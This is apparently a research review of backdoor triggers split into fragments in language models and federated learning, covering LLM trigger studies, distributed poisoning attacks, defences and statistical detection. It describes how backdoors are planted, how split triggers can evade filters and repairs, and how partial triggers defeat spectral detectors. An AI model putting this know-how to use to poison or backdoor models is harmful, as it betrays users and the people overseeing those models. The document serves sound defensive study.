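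Kulumba and colleagues took the average raw score of a set of French tokens and subtracted the average for a set of English ones. A positive difference means the model favours French. This measure suits the question because rescaled scores and decisions can hide additivity.

To find the parts of the model that carry the trigger's effect, they used activation patching, which takes three runs:

- Run the model on a text with the trigger and record its internal values.
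- Run it again with noise in place of the trigger, so that it favours English.
- Repeat the noisy run, but restore the recorded value of one component.

If the restored value moves the model back towards French, that component carries part of the effect. With D for the French-minus-English difference, its share is

(D_patched − D_noise) / (D_trigger − D_noise)

The median difference was about +5.5 with the trigger and −0.9 with noise, a gap of about 6.4. A head that raised the difference from −0.9 to −0.7 would recover 0.2 of that gap, or about 3%.

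The researchers patched all 128 heads in layers 3 to 6, where the model gathers information about the trigger into the final position. No single head accounted for more than about 3% of the effect, and the top ten together accounted for 20% to 25%. After those layers, the switch to French depended on the final position. Corrupting that position at any layer eliminated the switch, but it also damaged the model's other abilities. In the last few layers, corrupting the other eight trigger positions made hardly any difference.

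This resembles many small payments arriving in one account, except that the contributions come from attention heads rather than words. A head might respond only to a combination of tokens, in which case its 3% doesn't measure what each word contributes alone.

Small shares can also mislead when components duplicate one another. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) found that no block of four consecutive layers was necessary for a backdoor in a small 32-layer model, but that the first eight layers together were. Someone who tested layers 0 to 3 and layers 4 to 7 separately would find each block unnecessary and might wrongly conclude that the backdoor would work without both.

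The shares in Gaperon-8B don't add up neatly either. Restoring the last MLP recovered about 62% of the effect, but restoring any single MLP in layers 5 to 30 gave a negative share, between −5% and −20%. Kulumba and colleagues attribute the negative values to a mismatch between the restored component and the noisy values around it.

The choice of noise also matters. Restoring the final position at layer 3 recovered 1% of the effect when random numbers replaced the trigger and 47% when common English words did. From layer 7 onwards, the two kinds of noise gave results within about three percentage points of each other.

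### Words in any order, tokens in one

Kulumba and colleagues also rearranged the trigger. They first kept each word intact and tried all six orders of the three words, here called A, B and C:

| Word order | Switched to French |
|---|---|
| A B C (original) | 98.9% |
| B A C | 96.6% |
| C A B | 96.4% |
| B C A | 96.4% |
| A C B | 96.2% |
| C B A | 69.8% |

They then shuffled the nine tokens at random, which nearly always breaks up the words. The median score difference fell from +5.5 to −0.5, close to the −0.7 for text with no trigger. The model favoured French on 98% of prompts with the intact trigger and 12% with shuffled tokens. None of the 128 heads had a noticeable effect on the shuffled version.

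The effects of tokens within a word are therefore not additive. All nine tokens are still in the prompt after shuffling, so if each made a fixed contribution, the total would stay the same, just as depositing the same nine amounts in a different order gives the same balance.

Whole words look much more like deposits, since five of the six possible orders of the three words work almost equally well. Kulumba and colleagues infer that early attention heads assemble each word from its tokens and then add the three results to the residual stream, where their order doesn't matter "as long as all three are present".

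But a rule can ignore order without being additive. A safe that needs three keys may accept them in any order, but one key alone does not partly open it. The all-required rule and a sum would give the same results for the first five rows of the table. Neither fits the last row perfectly, because both predict that reversing the words would make no difference.

Testing only one or two of the three trigger words would distinguish between the two explanations, but Kulumba and colleagues report no such test. They say all three words must be present, but the appendix they cite for this describes blocking the model's attention to the entire trigger, which can't show what each word does. Their additive account is a plausible inference from the word-order results.

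### Where the trigger joins ordinary French

A researcher looking for partial effects could also miss them by looking in the wrong place. Kulumba and colleagues trained probes, simple classifiers that read the model's internal values and judge whether a text is French or English. The probes recognised real French at every layer. With the trigger, they detected almost no French through most of the later middle layers, particularly layers 17 to 26, but classified the text as French with near certainty at the last layer. The signal must still have been present in those middle layers, because corrupting the final position at any of them stopped the switch to French.

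If each Latin word contributed a third of the signal, these probes would miss each third as well as the whole. Kulumba and colleagues suggest that the probes fail because the signal is at right angles to the direction that normally separates French from English in the model. But they also found that this direction was not stable in many of the layers concerned, so their explanation is less certain than the finding that the probes fail.

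*Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues, 2026), an earlier study by the same group, helps to explain where the signal reappears. The group patched attention heads in Gaperon models with 1, 8 and 24 billion weights. They listed the ten heads that responded most to a language-switching trigger and the ten that responded most to ordinary text in the target language. Between three and six heads were on both lists. Dividing that number by the number of heads on at least one list gives 0.18 to 0.43, whereas chance would give less than 0.01.

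In the 8B model, the clearest overlap for French was in layers 27 and 30, just after the layers where Kulumba's probes detected nothing. The model may therefore process the trigger separately through most of its layers and combine it with the ordinary evidence for French near the end. If so, the effect of one fragment could depend on how much French the rest of the prompt contains. A simple sum of trigger words would not account for that, even if the words' effects added up perfectly among themselves.

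The overlap doesn't prove that the trigger needs those heads. When Lasnier and colleagues disabled the shared heads, the models became clearly worse at predicting German continuations, but the two larger models showed no significant effect on French. The researchers suspect French is close to a default language for these models. They also compared whole triggers with fake Latin phrases of the same length, so this study provides no scores for single words either.

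An internal feature that reliably detects a trigger may have no effect on the output. In *LLM Forensics*, Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues (2026) used sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into many features, only a few of which are active at once. At layer 15 of the 8B model, they found features in the attention heads, the MLP and the residual stream that each identified the French trigger perfectly or almost perfectly. In one run, deleting the selected features from the residual stream cut French continuations from 82% to 3%. Deleting those in the attention heads or the MLP rarely had much effect. A single Latin word might activate such a feature without making the model more likely to continue in French, so a test of additivity has to include the output score.

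### One word at a time

Sivapiromrat, Zhang and colleagues (2025) came closest to testing separate fragments in *Multi-Trigger Poisoning Amplifies Backdoor Vulnerabilities in LLMs*. They trained three small language models to classify text, with "James Bond" as a trigger for the wrong answer, and then tested "James" and "Bond" separately. The training included no negative examples.

The table shows how often the models gave the attacker's answer. The rates with neither word present come from a related experiment with an unused pair of names. The last column adds the two words' separate effects to those rates.

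| Model | Neither word | "James" | "Bond" | Both | Both, if rates were additive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2-3B | 19.9% | 42.7% | 40.8% | 86.8% | 63.6% |
| Qwen 2.5-3B | 18.8% | 43.2% | 41.8% | 86.4% | 66.3% |
| Gemma 2-2B | 20.1% | 49.9% | 47.3% | 98.3% | 77.1% |

Each word clearly has an effect alone, and the effect of the pair is 20 to 23 percentage points larger than the sum of the two separate effects. This positive interaction appears only in the rates.

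Additive effects on raw scores could produce the same pattern. Suppose each word adds 2 to the raw score of the wrong answer. Without either word, 20 out of 100 reviews get the wrong answer. Another 22 need an increase of at most 2 to get it, 45 need between 2 and 4, and 13 need more than 4. Either word alone then produces 42 wrong answers and both together produce 87, which are almost exactly the results for Llama.

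A further experiment is harder to reconcile with the idea that the fragments add up. Sivapiromrat and colleagues inserted neutral words between "James" and "Bond" and measured the attack success rate again. They tested one Llama model trained with a single trigger and another trained with several name pairs, such as "Jim Bar", whose internal representations were very similar to that of "James Bond".

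| Words inserted | Trained on "James Bond" only | Trained on similar triggers too |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 86.8% | 88.2% |
| 1 | 74.3% | 89.1% |
| 2 | 50.0% | 89.8% |
| 3 | 45.1% | 87.2% |
| 20 | 43.7% | 86.4% |

In the model with one trigger, the distance between the names mattered a great deal, which it wouldn't if each name made a fixed contribution. When the names were 20 words apart, "Bond" added almost nothing to the effect of "James" alone. Putting "Bond" first also made the trigger much less effective. The model had evidently learned something about the phrase as well as its parts.

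In the model trained on similar triggers, by contrast, distance made almost no difference, and "James" alone worked 70.9% of the time, up from 42.7%. A sum could explain these results, but so could a rule under which either name is often enough. The additional training examples probably explain only part of the change, because adding triggers with less similar representations left "James" at 43.0%. Networks of the same design can therefore respond differently to the same two words, depending on what else was in the training data.

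The altered triggers in *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* were all shortened versions of the originals, and they often still produced harmful answers. In a Llama model whose trigger was "Discussing OpenAI", the full phrase worked on 66% of harmful questions, "Discussing" on 60% and "OpenAI" on 64%. If these words contribute to a sum, either one alone is nearly enough to reach the threshold.

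The comparison doesn't include the same questions without a trigger, which weakens the evidence. Even the fragment "Dis" produced harmful answers 36% of the time, but the researchers had trained the model to answer harmful questions, so it may have become more willing to answer them in general. Each rate also comes from only 50 questions, which gives a standard error of about seven percentage points, so a difference between two fragments could easily be due to chance.

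### Several triggers in one network

Separate triggers in the same network can also affect one another. In *Shortcuts Everywhere and Nowhere*, Li, He and colleagues (2024) put ten triggers, including a single pixel, a small patch and a slight warp, into image classifiers. When the networks learned all ten at once, with the same target answer, the average attack success rate was 98.5%. The triggers could evidently coexist, at least when a tenth of the training images carried one of them.

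Adding the triggers one after another gave very different results. The single-pixel trigger initially worked 91.9% of the time. This fell to 41.0% after the network learned the patch trigger, and to 2.5% after it learned a third. But training on one trigger sometimes restored another. The patch trigger's success rate had fallen to 45% but returned to 100% when the network learned a trigger with a similar pattern. In financial structuring, a new deposit doesn't erase or restore earlier ones.

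These interactions occur during training and don't show how several triggers combine in one input. Li and colleagues came closer to testing that by blending four triggers into one and training a network on the mixture. The blend worked at least 90% of the time, while two of its components, a colour filter and a warp, worked about 53% and 21% of the time on their own. The network had therefore not learned to respond only when all four were present. But without scores for the pairs and groups of three, we can't tell whether the components' effects add up.

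Two triggers can share internal features without interfering with each other, as the French and German triggers in Gaperon show. Antoun and colleagues found features that responded to both in 13 of the 27 layers they could compare in the 8B model, but none in the 1B model. These shared features might allow half of a French trigger and half of a German one to have a combined effect, but none of these studies tested this.

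### Backdoors that keep a count

Some recent backdoors are cumulative by design. *Cancerous Backdoor Attack* (Imu, Nahid and colleagues, 2026) describes one that makes a model's reasoning worse as a user's messages mention more of eight ordinary terms. The first two terms have no visible effect. With three or four, the explanations start to leave out necessary steps, and with five or six they contain errors but still reach the right answer. With seven or eight, the answer is wrong too. Across three models and three sets of reasoning problems, the average rate of the intended behaviour at each stage was between 75.6% and 99.5%.

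This is the nearest equivalent to a bank's daily total, with a running count and fixed thresholds. However, a repeated term isn't counted again, whereas a second $8,000 deposit adds as much to the bank's total as the first.

However, a separate program outside the network keeps the count and passes the model a hidden signal for the current stage. The model learned four behaviours and four signals, and the researchers spread the terms across all the stages in training so that no term would become linked to a particular stage. The results show that an attacker can build addition into the surrounding software, but they are not evidence that a network adds up fragments itself.

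Imu and colleagues also describe earlier designs that work over time. One counts how often a trigger has appeared and stays inactive until a set point. Another carries hidden information from one conversation to the next and activates after a particular sequence of events. Both are cumulative in that they depend on past events, but the second is more like a combination lock than a running total because it requires a particular sequence.

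### Scoring every subset

A direct test would measure the raw score for every subset of a trigger's fragments, including the empty one. Gaperon's trigger has three Latin words, so this would take only eight measurements per prompt. Replacing the missing words with neutral words of the same length would keep the remaining words in their original positions.

The published scores already give the two ends of the scale. The median French-minus-English difference is −0.7 without the trigger and +5.5 with all three words, a rise of 6.2. If the words contributed equal shares, each would add about 2.1:

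| Latin words present | Equal additive shares | All three required |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.7 | −0.7 |
| 1 | 1.4 | −0.7 |
| 2 | 3.4 | −0.7 |
| 3 | 5.5 | 5.5 |

If the three words contributed equally, one word would already push the typical prompt's score above zero, so the model would favour French. This seems to conflict with the statement by Kulumba and colleagues that all three words must be present. They could both be true if the words' effects add up in the early layers and a later layer suppresses the total until it is large enough. The test should record the residual stream at the final trigger position after about layer 7, as well as the output score. If the effects added up in the residual stream but not in the output score, the network would be adding up fragments and then applying a threshold, much as a bank does with deposits.

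The shares needn't be equal, and prompts may differ, so the comparison has to use the same prompts throughout and check each pair's score against the scores for each of its words alone. A trigger trained with negative examples should be tested the same way, because that training might also remove the partial scores. Testing Huang and colleagues' two-word trigger would take four scores per prompt: with neither word, with "instantly" alone, with "frankly" alone, and with both.

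## Does splitting help the attacker, or do extra attackers?

In federated learning, splitting a trigger among several participants also adds attackers, and either change could explain the attack's success. For years, the evidence that splitting helps the attacker came from comparisons with a single attacker who had the whole trigger, which can't show which change was responsible.

### Four attackers against one

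*DBA* (Xie, Huang and colleagues, 2020) introduced the distributed backdoor attack and tested it on loan records and three sets of images. For the images, the trigger was four short white bars near the top left corner. Each of four malicious participants added a different bar to some of its training images and gave those images a false label. The researchers then put all four bars on the test images. For comparison, they also trained models with a single malicious participant that used the whole trigger.

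The split attack did better on all four datasets when the attackers took part in every round. In another version, each attacker took part only once and enlarged its update to outweigh the honest ones. Fifty rounds later, the split trigger still worked on 89% of handwritten digits, compared with 21% for the single attacker's trigger.

Xie and colleagues tried to make the comparison fair by keeping the total number of altered pixels about equal. On the digit images, each bar had 4 pixels and the whole trigger had 16. If every attacker alters 100 images, four attackers with one bar each alter 1,600 pixels across 400 images, while one attacker with the whole trigger alters 1,600 pixels across 100. The pixel totals are equal, but the four attackers poison four times as many images and send four times as many updates.

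The same problem affects the evidence that splitting evades defences. Under FoolsGold, which reduces the weight of participants whose updates look alike, the split attack reached 91.55% on the digits by round 30, while the single attacker reached 2.91%. But FoolsGold gave the single attacker a full weight of 1.00 and the four attackers almost full weight too, for a total of 3.98. Both attacks therefore got past the defence, and the split attack had nearly four times the influence on the model. Splitting may still have helped, since four attackers with the same trigger might have looked more alike and lost weight, but the experiment didn't test this.

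There is better evidence that the individual updates were less conspicuous. RFA, another defence, replaces the average of the updates with a kind of median, so outliers count for less. On the digits, the four attackers' updates were an average of 1.03 to 1.48 from this median, compared with 2.57 for the single attacker's. Even this difference could partly be due to the number of attackers, because four malicious updates out of ten can pull the median towards themselves.

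An appendix to the paper comes closer to separating the two effects. In one test, the single attacker sent as many updates as the four attackers did, each with a quarter of the usual share of poisoned examples. The split attack did better on the loan and digit datasets, and the single attacker did better on the two harder image datasets. The researchers described this test as not totally fair, because one participant could attack several times while each of the others attacked once. In a second test, the single attacker instead used a quarter of its data for each update, and the split attack lasted longer on all three image datasets.

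### What later studies compared

Later attacks often added attackers as well. In *Beyond Traditional Threats*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) gave each attacker a different incomplete combination of the four fragments. There are 14 such combinations, so the attack needed 14 malicious participants. After 120 further rounds of honest training, its success rate exceeded the original distributed attack's by 34.9 percentage points on handwritten digits, 8.8 points on small photographs and 56.8 points on road signs. The study matched the number of trigger pixels but not the number of attackers.

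Some designers of distributed attacks had already noticed that splitting a trigger can lower its success rate. *DBA-DFL* (Liu, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) studied federated learning without a central server, where participants exchange models with their neighbours. With equal numbers of trigger pixels, the whole trigger worked 78.2% of the time under one training method, compared with 65.6% for the plain split. Under another method, the whole trigger worked 76.4% of the time and the plain split 71.2%. The paper calls this result "against the motivation of DBA". Its own attack gave each group of nearby attackers a complete set of fragments, which raised success to 80.1% under the first method and 83.1% under the second.

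In *Unveiling Hidden Threats*, Wang, Shen and Lam (2025) argue that splitting weakens each fragment, so the attackers need more poisoned data. They model the success rate of a distributed attack as

1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ) + d, where z = Σ SᵢNᵢ/Cᵢ

Here Sᵢ is the strength of fragment i, Nᵢ is the number of examples poisoned with it, Cᵢ is the size of that attacker's dataset, and d is a negative constant. Suppose the whole trigger has a strength of 8 and each attacker poisons a tenth of its data. One attacker with the whole trigger gives z = 0.8. Four attackers whose fragments each have a strength of 2 also give 0.8, but four attackers with the whole trigger give 3.2. Under this formula, if each fragment has only its proportional share of the strength, the entire gain comes from the extra attackers. The formula is an assumption, though, and later measurements suggest that fragments can be much stronger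 than their proportional share.

Other evidence also suggests that extra attackers help. Sun and colleagues found in 2019 that, without defences, a backdoor's success depended largely on the share of participants who were malicious. Lian and colleagues report that, in tests by Dao and colleagues, a split trigger was weaker than a whole one when the share of attackers was equal, though the pattern on each image also differed between the two attacks.

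Lian and colleagues reviewed 19 studies of backdoor attacks by several participants. None compared attackers using a split trigger with the same attackers using the whole trigger. Twelve didn't report how long the backdoor lasted after the attackers stopped.

They also examined 15 prominent papers that used the attack by Xie's team as a baseline, 11 on defences and four on other attacks. The selection wasn't a complete survey. Four of the papers didn't give the number of participants in the distributed attack. One deliberately included a whole-trigger attack with the same number of attackers, and three others had one somewhere in their experiments, but none of these four presented it as a test of splitting. None of the 15 checked whether a single trigger fragment still worked after the defence.

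### Changing one thing at a time

The review's own experiments supplied the missing comparison. Lian and colleagues trained models with one attacker using the whole trigger (A), four attackers using the whole trigger (B) and four attackers using one fragment each (C). Everything else, including the data and the order in which the server selected participants, stayed the same. If the letters stand for the attack success rates, then

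C − A = (B − A) + (C − B)

The left side is the advantage that earlier studies credited to splitting. The first bracket is the effect of adding attackers, and the second is the effect of dividing the trigger among them.

In the main setting, the server picked ten of 100 participants at random in each of 200 rounds. One attacker therefore took part about 20 times, and four attackers took part about 80 times between them. Another 100 rounds followed with honest participants only. The study had 875 runs, with each comparison repeated five times. The table gives average success rates for three of the networks, with the trigger's four bars close together as in the original attack.

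| Images and network | When measured | One attacker, whole trigger | Four attackers, whole trigger | Four attackers, split trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small photographs, ResNet-18 | End of attack | 51.5% | 87.0% | 86.4% |
| | 100 rounds later | 17.2% | 53.2% | 43.6% |
| Small photographs, VGG-11 | End of attack | 46.3% | 81.1% | 75.4% |
| | 100 rounds later | 23.7% | 60.8% | 44.3% |
| Pictures of clothing, simple network | End of attack | 63.9% | 97.8% | 99.4% |
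| | 100 rounds later | 62.3% | 96.1% | 98.2% |

With ResNet-18, the split attack finished 34.9 points ahead of the single attacker because it used more attackers. The extra attackers added 35.5 points, and splitting took away 0.6. After another 100 rounds, the loss from splitting had grown to almost ten points.

Adding attackers raised the success rate in every repetition of all 30 comparisons. The smallest average gain was 7.5 points, on handwritten digits, where a single attacker already succeeded about 92% of the time. The largest was 83.4 points, from using 14 attackers instead of one on the pictures of clothing.

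When the researchers gave whole and split triggers an equal chance at tuned training, splitting the trigger among the same attackers changed the success rate by between −16.5 and +18.5 points. They had first given each attacker the amount of training that worked for the whole trigger. On two small image networks, that was often too little for the split trigger, which trailed by as much as 56 points. When they chose the best of three settings for each trigger, the split trigger did between 0.8 and 8.7 points better. An attacker who splits a trigger may therefore need to train longer, even if the final success rate is no lower.

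Lian and colleagues also reproduced the version in which each attacker sends one enlarged update. After 100 rounds, the split attack was 8.5 points ahead of a single attacker who sent one update, which agrees with the original finding. Four attackers with the whole trigger were 22.8 points ahead. A single attacker who sent four updates was 6.1 points behind those four and about seven points ahead of the split attack. The number of poisoned updates therefore mattered more than the number of attackers.

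Splitting looked somewhat more useful when attackers used combinations of fragments. At the end of the attack on the photographs, 14 attackers with different combinations did 1.0 point better than 14 with the whole trigger, and after 100 more rounds they did 9.1 points better. But increasing the number of attackers from one to 14 had added 48.7 points at the end of the attack and 58.2 points after the extra rounds.

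Most of the gain resembles hiring more depositors who each bring additional cash, whereas real smurfing divides a fixed amount among depositors. Six people who each deposit $8,000 put more into an account than one person who deposits $8,000, without dividing a larger sum.

Each image poisoned by the split attackers carried only a quarter of the trigger, which may have put them at a disadvantage. To test this, the study had four attackers use the whole trigger on a quarter as many images. On the photographs with ResNet-18, the split trigger was then 5.8 points ahead when the attack ended, but 1.5 points behind after 100 rounds. No comparison can match the numbers of both poisoned images and trigger pixels, so the answer depends partly on which is scarcer for the attacker.

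### Fragments that work alone

Dividing the trigger had a much clearer effect on what the network learned. Lian and colleagues tested each model with every combination of the four fragments. In models trained on separate fragments, the best single fragment achieved a median of 86% of the full trigger's success rate. In models trained on the whole trigger, the median was 19%.

| | Trained on fragments | Trained on the whole trigger |
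|---|---|---|
| Best fragment's success as a share of the full trigger's (median) | 86% | 19% |
| What the full trigger adds to the best fragment (median) | 13.2 points | 76.0 points |
| Models in which one fragment alone worked at least 80% of the time | 19 of 60 | 0 of 60 |

No model of either kind needed all four fragments. To count as needing them all, a model had to give the attacker's answer at least 80% of the time with the full trigger and at most 20% of the time with any incomplete one.

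The attackers' training methods help explain this. In the text backdoor by Huang and colleagues, negative examples taught the model to answer normally when the input contained only one fragment. In the distributed attack, a participant instead pairs a single fragment with the false answer. The network therefore learns several triggers with the same target, and the attacker uses them together at the end. Xie and colleagues showed a handwritten 4 that their model still classified as a 4 with any one bar added and as a 2 with all four. But that was one image, and they also found that fragments sometimes worked alone, though less often than the full trigger.

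Judged by success rates, such a trigger is neither additive nor conjunctive, because a single fragment can have 86% of the full trigger's effect. Four equal fragments that added up like deposits would each have about 25%, and fragments that worked only in combination would each have almost none. The fragments' effects on the networks' raw scores might still add up, but the study recorded only the networks' answers.

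This weakens the comparison with structuring. A launderer needs all six deposits to move the whole sum, but an attacker whose best fragment nearly works alone gains little from adding the others when triggering the backdoor. The other fragments help mainly during training, when updates from several attackers keep the backdoor from fading.

Some overlap between the fragments helped the backdoor last. When each attacker used two neighbouring bars instead of one, the backdoor's success rate on the photographs was 10 to 14 points higher after 100 honest rounds. It lasted about as well as with the whole trigger, although each poisoned image carried half as many trigger pixels.

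### Fragments in the corners

Splitting did help when the fragments were far apart. On the photographs with ResNet-18, Lian and colleagues compared three positions for the four bars and measured the effect of splitting 100 rounds after the attack:

| Position of the bars | Effect of splitting among the same attackers |
|---|---|
| Close together | −9.6 points |
| 8 pixels apart | +3.8 points |
| In the four corners | +16.6 points |

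Moving the bars to the corners raised the split trigger's success by 28.5 points, but the whole trigger's by only 2.3. The corner layout also helped on VGG-11, greyscale photographs and road signs, though the gain on road signs was at most 2.6 points.

Smurfs likewise benefit from using different banks, because no bank sees all the deposits. Avoiding detection can't explain these results, though, since the server was not running any defence. The researchers don't know why the corners helped. The distance between the bars or their position near the edges may have been responsible.

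Xie and colleagues had found the reverse. In their tests, attacks with the bars in the corners of the image had low success rates on all three image datasets. They suggested that the network processes small neighbourhoods of an image and so can't detect distant bars as one pattern. The distance would matter less if each bar could work as a separate trigger.

The experiments also differed in that Xie's team had each attacker send one enlarged update, while Lian's team tested the corners with ordinary updates over many rounds. In Lian's tests on two small networks, the split trigger also did badly in the corners, finishing about 63 points behind the whole trigger. Lian's team didn't repeat those runs with more training, which had removed most of the gap when the bars were close together. For now, the corner results are good evidence that layout can matter, but they don't reliably show when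 it will.

### Filters and repairs

Structuring is worthwhile because small deposits avoid the report. The corresponding test for a split trigger is whether a server's filter accepts more of the malicious updates. Lian and colleagues ran four defences against the same number of attackers with the whole trigger and with the bars split but close together. FLTrust, the only one not described earlier, compares each update with one that the server computes from a small set of clean images. These are the results for the photographs with ResNet-18 at the end of the attack:

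| Defence | Success, whole trigger | Success, split trigger | Malicious updates accepted, whole | Malicious updates accepted, split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size limit with added noise | 71.5% | 60.7% | 100% | 100% |
| FLAME | 27.7% | 8.8% | 21.8% | 16.6% |
| FLTrust | 20.6% | 6.6% | 63.5% | 58.2% |
| Multi-Krum | 9.4% | 3.0% | 5.2% | 3.6% |

The split trigger did worse against every defence, and none of the filters accepted more of its updates. This contradicts the idea that dividing a trigger makes each contribution look more innocent, at least for these defences and this layout. The study didn't rerun FoolsGold or RFA, the two defences Xie's team had tested in its main experiments, so we still don't know whether splitting makes attackers look less alike to FoolsGold. It also didn't test the filters against fragments in the corners.

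The corner layout did make the backdoor harder to repair. The researchers applied Neural Cleanse, which reconstructs a likely trigger and then trains the network to ignore it, to models at the end of the attack. With the bars close together, the repair cut the whole trigger's success rate from 87.0% to 20.9% and the split trigger's from 86.4% to 11.7%. With the bars in the corners, it cut the whole trigger's from 85.7% to 35.4%, but the split trigger's only from 92.7% to 58.4%. The split trigger's success rate was therefore 23.0 points higher than the whole trigger's after the repair, up from 7.1 points before it. It remained higher in all five repetitions.

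No model kept a working fragment after the repair removed the full trigger. In the corner layout, the full trigger still worked 58.4% of the time after the repair, while the best single fragment worked only 11.2% of the time. The repaired network had become more dependent on the combination. A defender who tested only single fragments would conclude that the repair had nearly succeeded, so defenders also need to test the full trigger.

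Two simpler repairs, removing inactive parts of the network and training it further on clean images, left both kinds of backdoor almost intact. All three repairs used only 100 clean images.

### How widely the result applies

The finding about extra attackers is better supported than the one about corners. It held in every repetition, on several datasets and networks, and is consistent with the fact that more attackers send more poisoned updates. The researchers added the corner and repair experiments after seeing their main results and describe them as exploratory. There were also only five repetitions, and if splitting made no difference, all five would point in the same direction by chance about 6% of the time (2 × ½⁵).

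All the experiments used visible patches on images, four fragments, and either four or 14 attackers. The undefended server took a plain average of the updates. None of the experiments tested attackers who adjust their triggers during training or split them across words. Lian and colleagues list text triggers in federated training as an open problem.

Their result also doesn't transfer directly to the two-word trigger of Huang and colleagues, where every fragment appeared in the same prompt. One attacker controlled all the training, so extra attackers can't explain that trigger's success.

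## Can a defender aggregate as a bank does?

A bank can total a customer's deposits because each one comes with a name and a dollar amount. A prompt with a split trigger contains all the pieces of the trigger, but nothing marks them, so the defender doesn't know what to add up.

### Four hundred scores

Suppose a detector gives each of 400 features a suspicion score. On clean inputs, the scores are independent and normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The detector raises an alarm if any score is above 4 or below -4. A single score crosses either threshold by chance about once in 16,000 clean inputs, so 400 scores produce a false alarm on 2.5% of clean inputs.

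An attacker's trigger then raises 16 of the scores by 1 each. The alarm rate rises only to about 4.5%, because a score raised by 1 rarely passes 4.

Adding up the right 16 scores works far better. Their total rises by 16, and because the scores are independent, its standard deviation is √16, or 4, so the signal is 4 standard deviations. The total of all 400 scores also rises by 16, but the 384 unaffected scores add only noise, which raises the standard deviation to √400, or 20, and reduces the signal to 0.8 standard deviations.

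A bank is in between, because it doesn't know which customer is structuring but does know which deposits belong to each customer. The equivalent defender knows that the scores come in 25 groups of 16 and that a trigger would affect one whole group. The table compares the checks when each has a 2.5% false alarm rate.

| What the defender checks | Signal, in standard deviations | Triggered inputs caught |
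|---|---|---|
| Each score separately | 1, in 16 scores | 4.5% |
| The total of all 400 scores | 0.8 | 7.6% |
| A total for each of 25 known groups | 4, in one group | 77% |
| The total of the right 16 scores | 4 | 96% |

Most of the improvement comes from knowing the groups, which a bank learns from identity checks. A defender who doesn't know them can't compensate by trying every group. There are about 10²⁸ possible groups of 16 scores from 400, and some will have suspiciously high totals on any input. The 16 highest scores on a clean input add up to about 34, while the 16 scores that the trigger raises add up to 16 on average.

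A two-word trigger would be even harder to detect. If each word's score rises by 1, the total rises by 2, with a standard deviation of √2, so the signal is 1.4 standard deviations even for a defender who knows both words.

### Looking for a surplus

The bank that counted 950 deposits where it expected 800 could tell that some customers were avoiding the report, though not which ones. Higher criticism is a statistical test that does much the same with scores. The statistician John Tukey introduced the idea with a story about a young researcher who runs 250 tests and is proud that 11 are significant at the 5% level. Chance alone would produce 12.5. Tukey proposed measuring the surplus in standard deviations:

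HC(α) = √N × (F(α) − α) / √(α(1 − α))

Here N is the number of tests, α is the significance level and F(α) is the share of tests significant at that level. The researcher's result is −0.43, so there is no surplus.

*Higher Criticism for Detecting Sparse Heterogeneous Mixtures* (Donoho and Jin, 2004) takes the largest value of HC(α) over a range of levels, so the analyst doesn't have to guess how high the affected scores will be. One simulation in the paper raised 1,000 scores out of a million by about 2.04. About 23 of the million scores should exceed 4.07 by chance, and the affected scores should add about 21 more. That surplus is 4.3 standard deviations, compared with 2.0 for the total of all the scores. The best threshold is twice the shift, because ordinary scores that high are so rare.

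Higher criticism doesn't help in the example with 400 scores, where the expected surplus peaks at about 0.8 standard deviations. Donoho and Jin (2015), in *Higher Criticism for Large-Scale Inference, Especially for Rare and Weak Effects*, give simulated thresholds for a 5% false alarm rate. For the version they often recommend, the threshold is 3.17 with 1,000 scores and hardly changes with more scores.

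The theory also gives a limit that applies to every method. If the share of affected scores is N^(−β) and each rises by √(2r ln N), detection with a very large N requires r to be greater than

- β − ½, if β is between ½ and ¾
- (1 − √(1 − β))², if β is between ¾ and 1

Higher criticism succeeds above this boundary without knowing β or r, while every method fails below it. In the 400-score example, β is 0.54 and r is 0.083, which is above the boundary of 0.037. The trigger is therefore detectable in theory, but 400 scores are far too few for the theory to apply. Donoho and Jin show how slowly the signal can grow near the boundary as scores are added. With β = 0.5 and r = 0.05, the expected surplus is 1.64 for a million scores and 2.29 for ten billion, which is still below the rough threshold of 2.50 for ten billion.

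The basic test also assumes that the scores are independent and that the analyst knows how they behave when nothing is wrong. Words in a sentence and neurons in a layer are often strongly correlated, and the 2015 review warns that the test can do badly if the analyst doesn't allow for such correlation. The second assumption can fail too. In data on 3,571 genes from leukaemia patients, Donoho and Jin found a surplus of 6.1. Under the normal distribution, the probability of a surplus at least this large arising by chance was about 1 in 20,000, but when they shuffled the actual data it was about 1 in 100.

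The test also requires a signal that can be added up across fragments. If a detector scores each fragment by what it does alone, a trigger that requires all its fragments may not raise any of those scores.

### Comparing many training examples

One input gives the defender a single set of 400 scores, while a poisoned training set gives thousands. If the same 16 features are high in every poisoned example, the defender can use that repetition to find which features belong together.

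Spectral signatures, a method that Brandon Tran, Jerry Li and Aleksander Mądry introduced in 2018, uses this repetition. The defender takes all the training examples with one label, records the network's internal features for each, and finds the direction v in which the examples vary most. Each example then gets the score

((h − h̄) · v)²

where h is the example's list of features and h̄ is the average for that label. The defender removes the examples with the highest scores and trains the network again.

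Suppose a label has 5,000 examples, 10% of them poisoned, and each poisoned example is 1 higher on the same 16 features. For clean data, the true variance is 1 in every direction, and chance would raise the largest measured variance only to about 1.65. The poisoning raises the variance to 1 + 0.1 × 0.9 × 16 = 2.44 in the direction that combines the 16 features equally, so that direction stands out. Along it, the poisoned examples are about 4 standard deviations from the clean ones, the same separation the defender would get by knowing the 16 features in advance.

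Activation clustering, which a team at IBM led by Bryant Chen proposed the same year, divides the examples with each label into two groups by their internal features. It then checks whether one group looks like a separate population, for instance because it is unusually small.

Both methods assume that poisoned examples look different from clean ones inside the network. In 2023, Xiangyu Qi and colleagues showed that this assumption can fail. In their attacks, each poisoned example contained only part of the trigger or a weakened version of it, while the test inputs contained a stronger trigger. Other training examples contained the trigger pattern but kept their correct labels, which discouraged the network from relying too heavily on the pattern. The network's internal representations of poisoned and clean examples then overlapped, and both methods often failed to separate them.

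In the numerical example, reducing the distance between poisoned and clean examples from 4 to 1 would reduce the variance from 2.44 to 1.09, well below the 1.65 that chance can produce. A partial trigger can therefore weaken the quantity the defender is adding up, whereas splitting a deposit leaves the customer's total unchanged. But Qi's team also added the correctly labelled examples, so splitting accounts for only part of their result.

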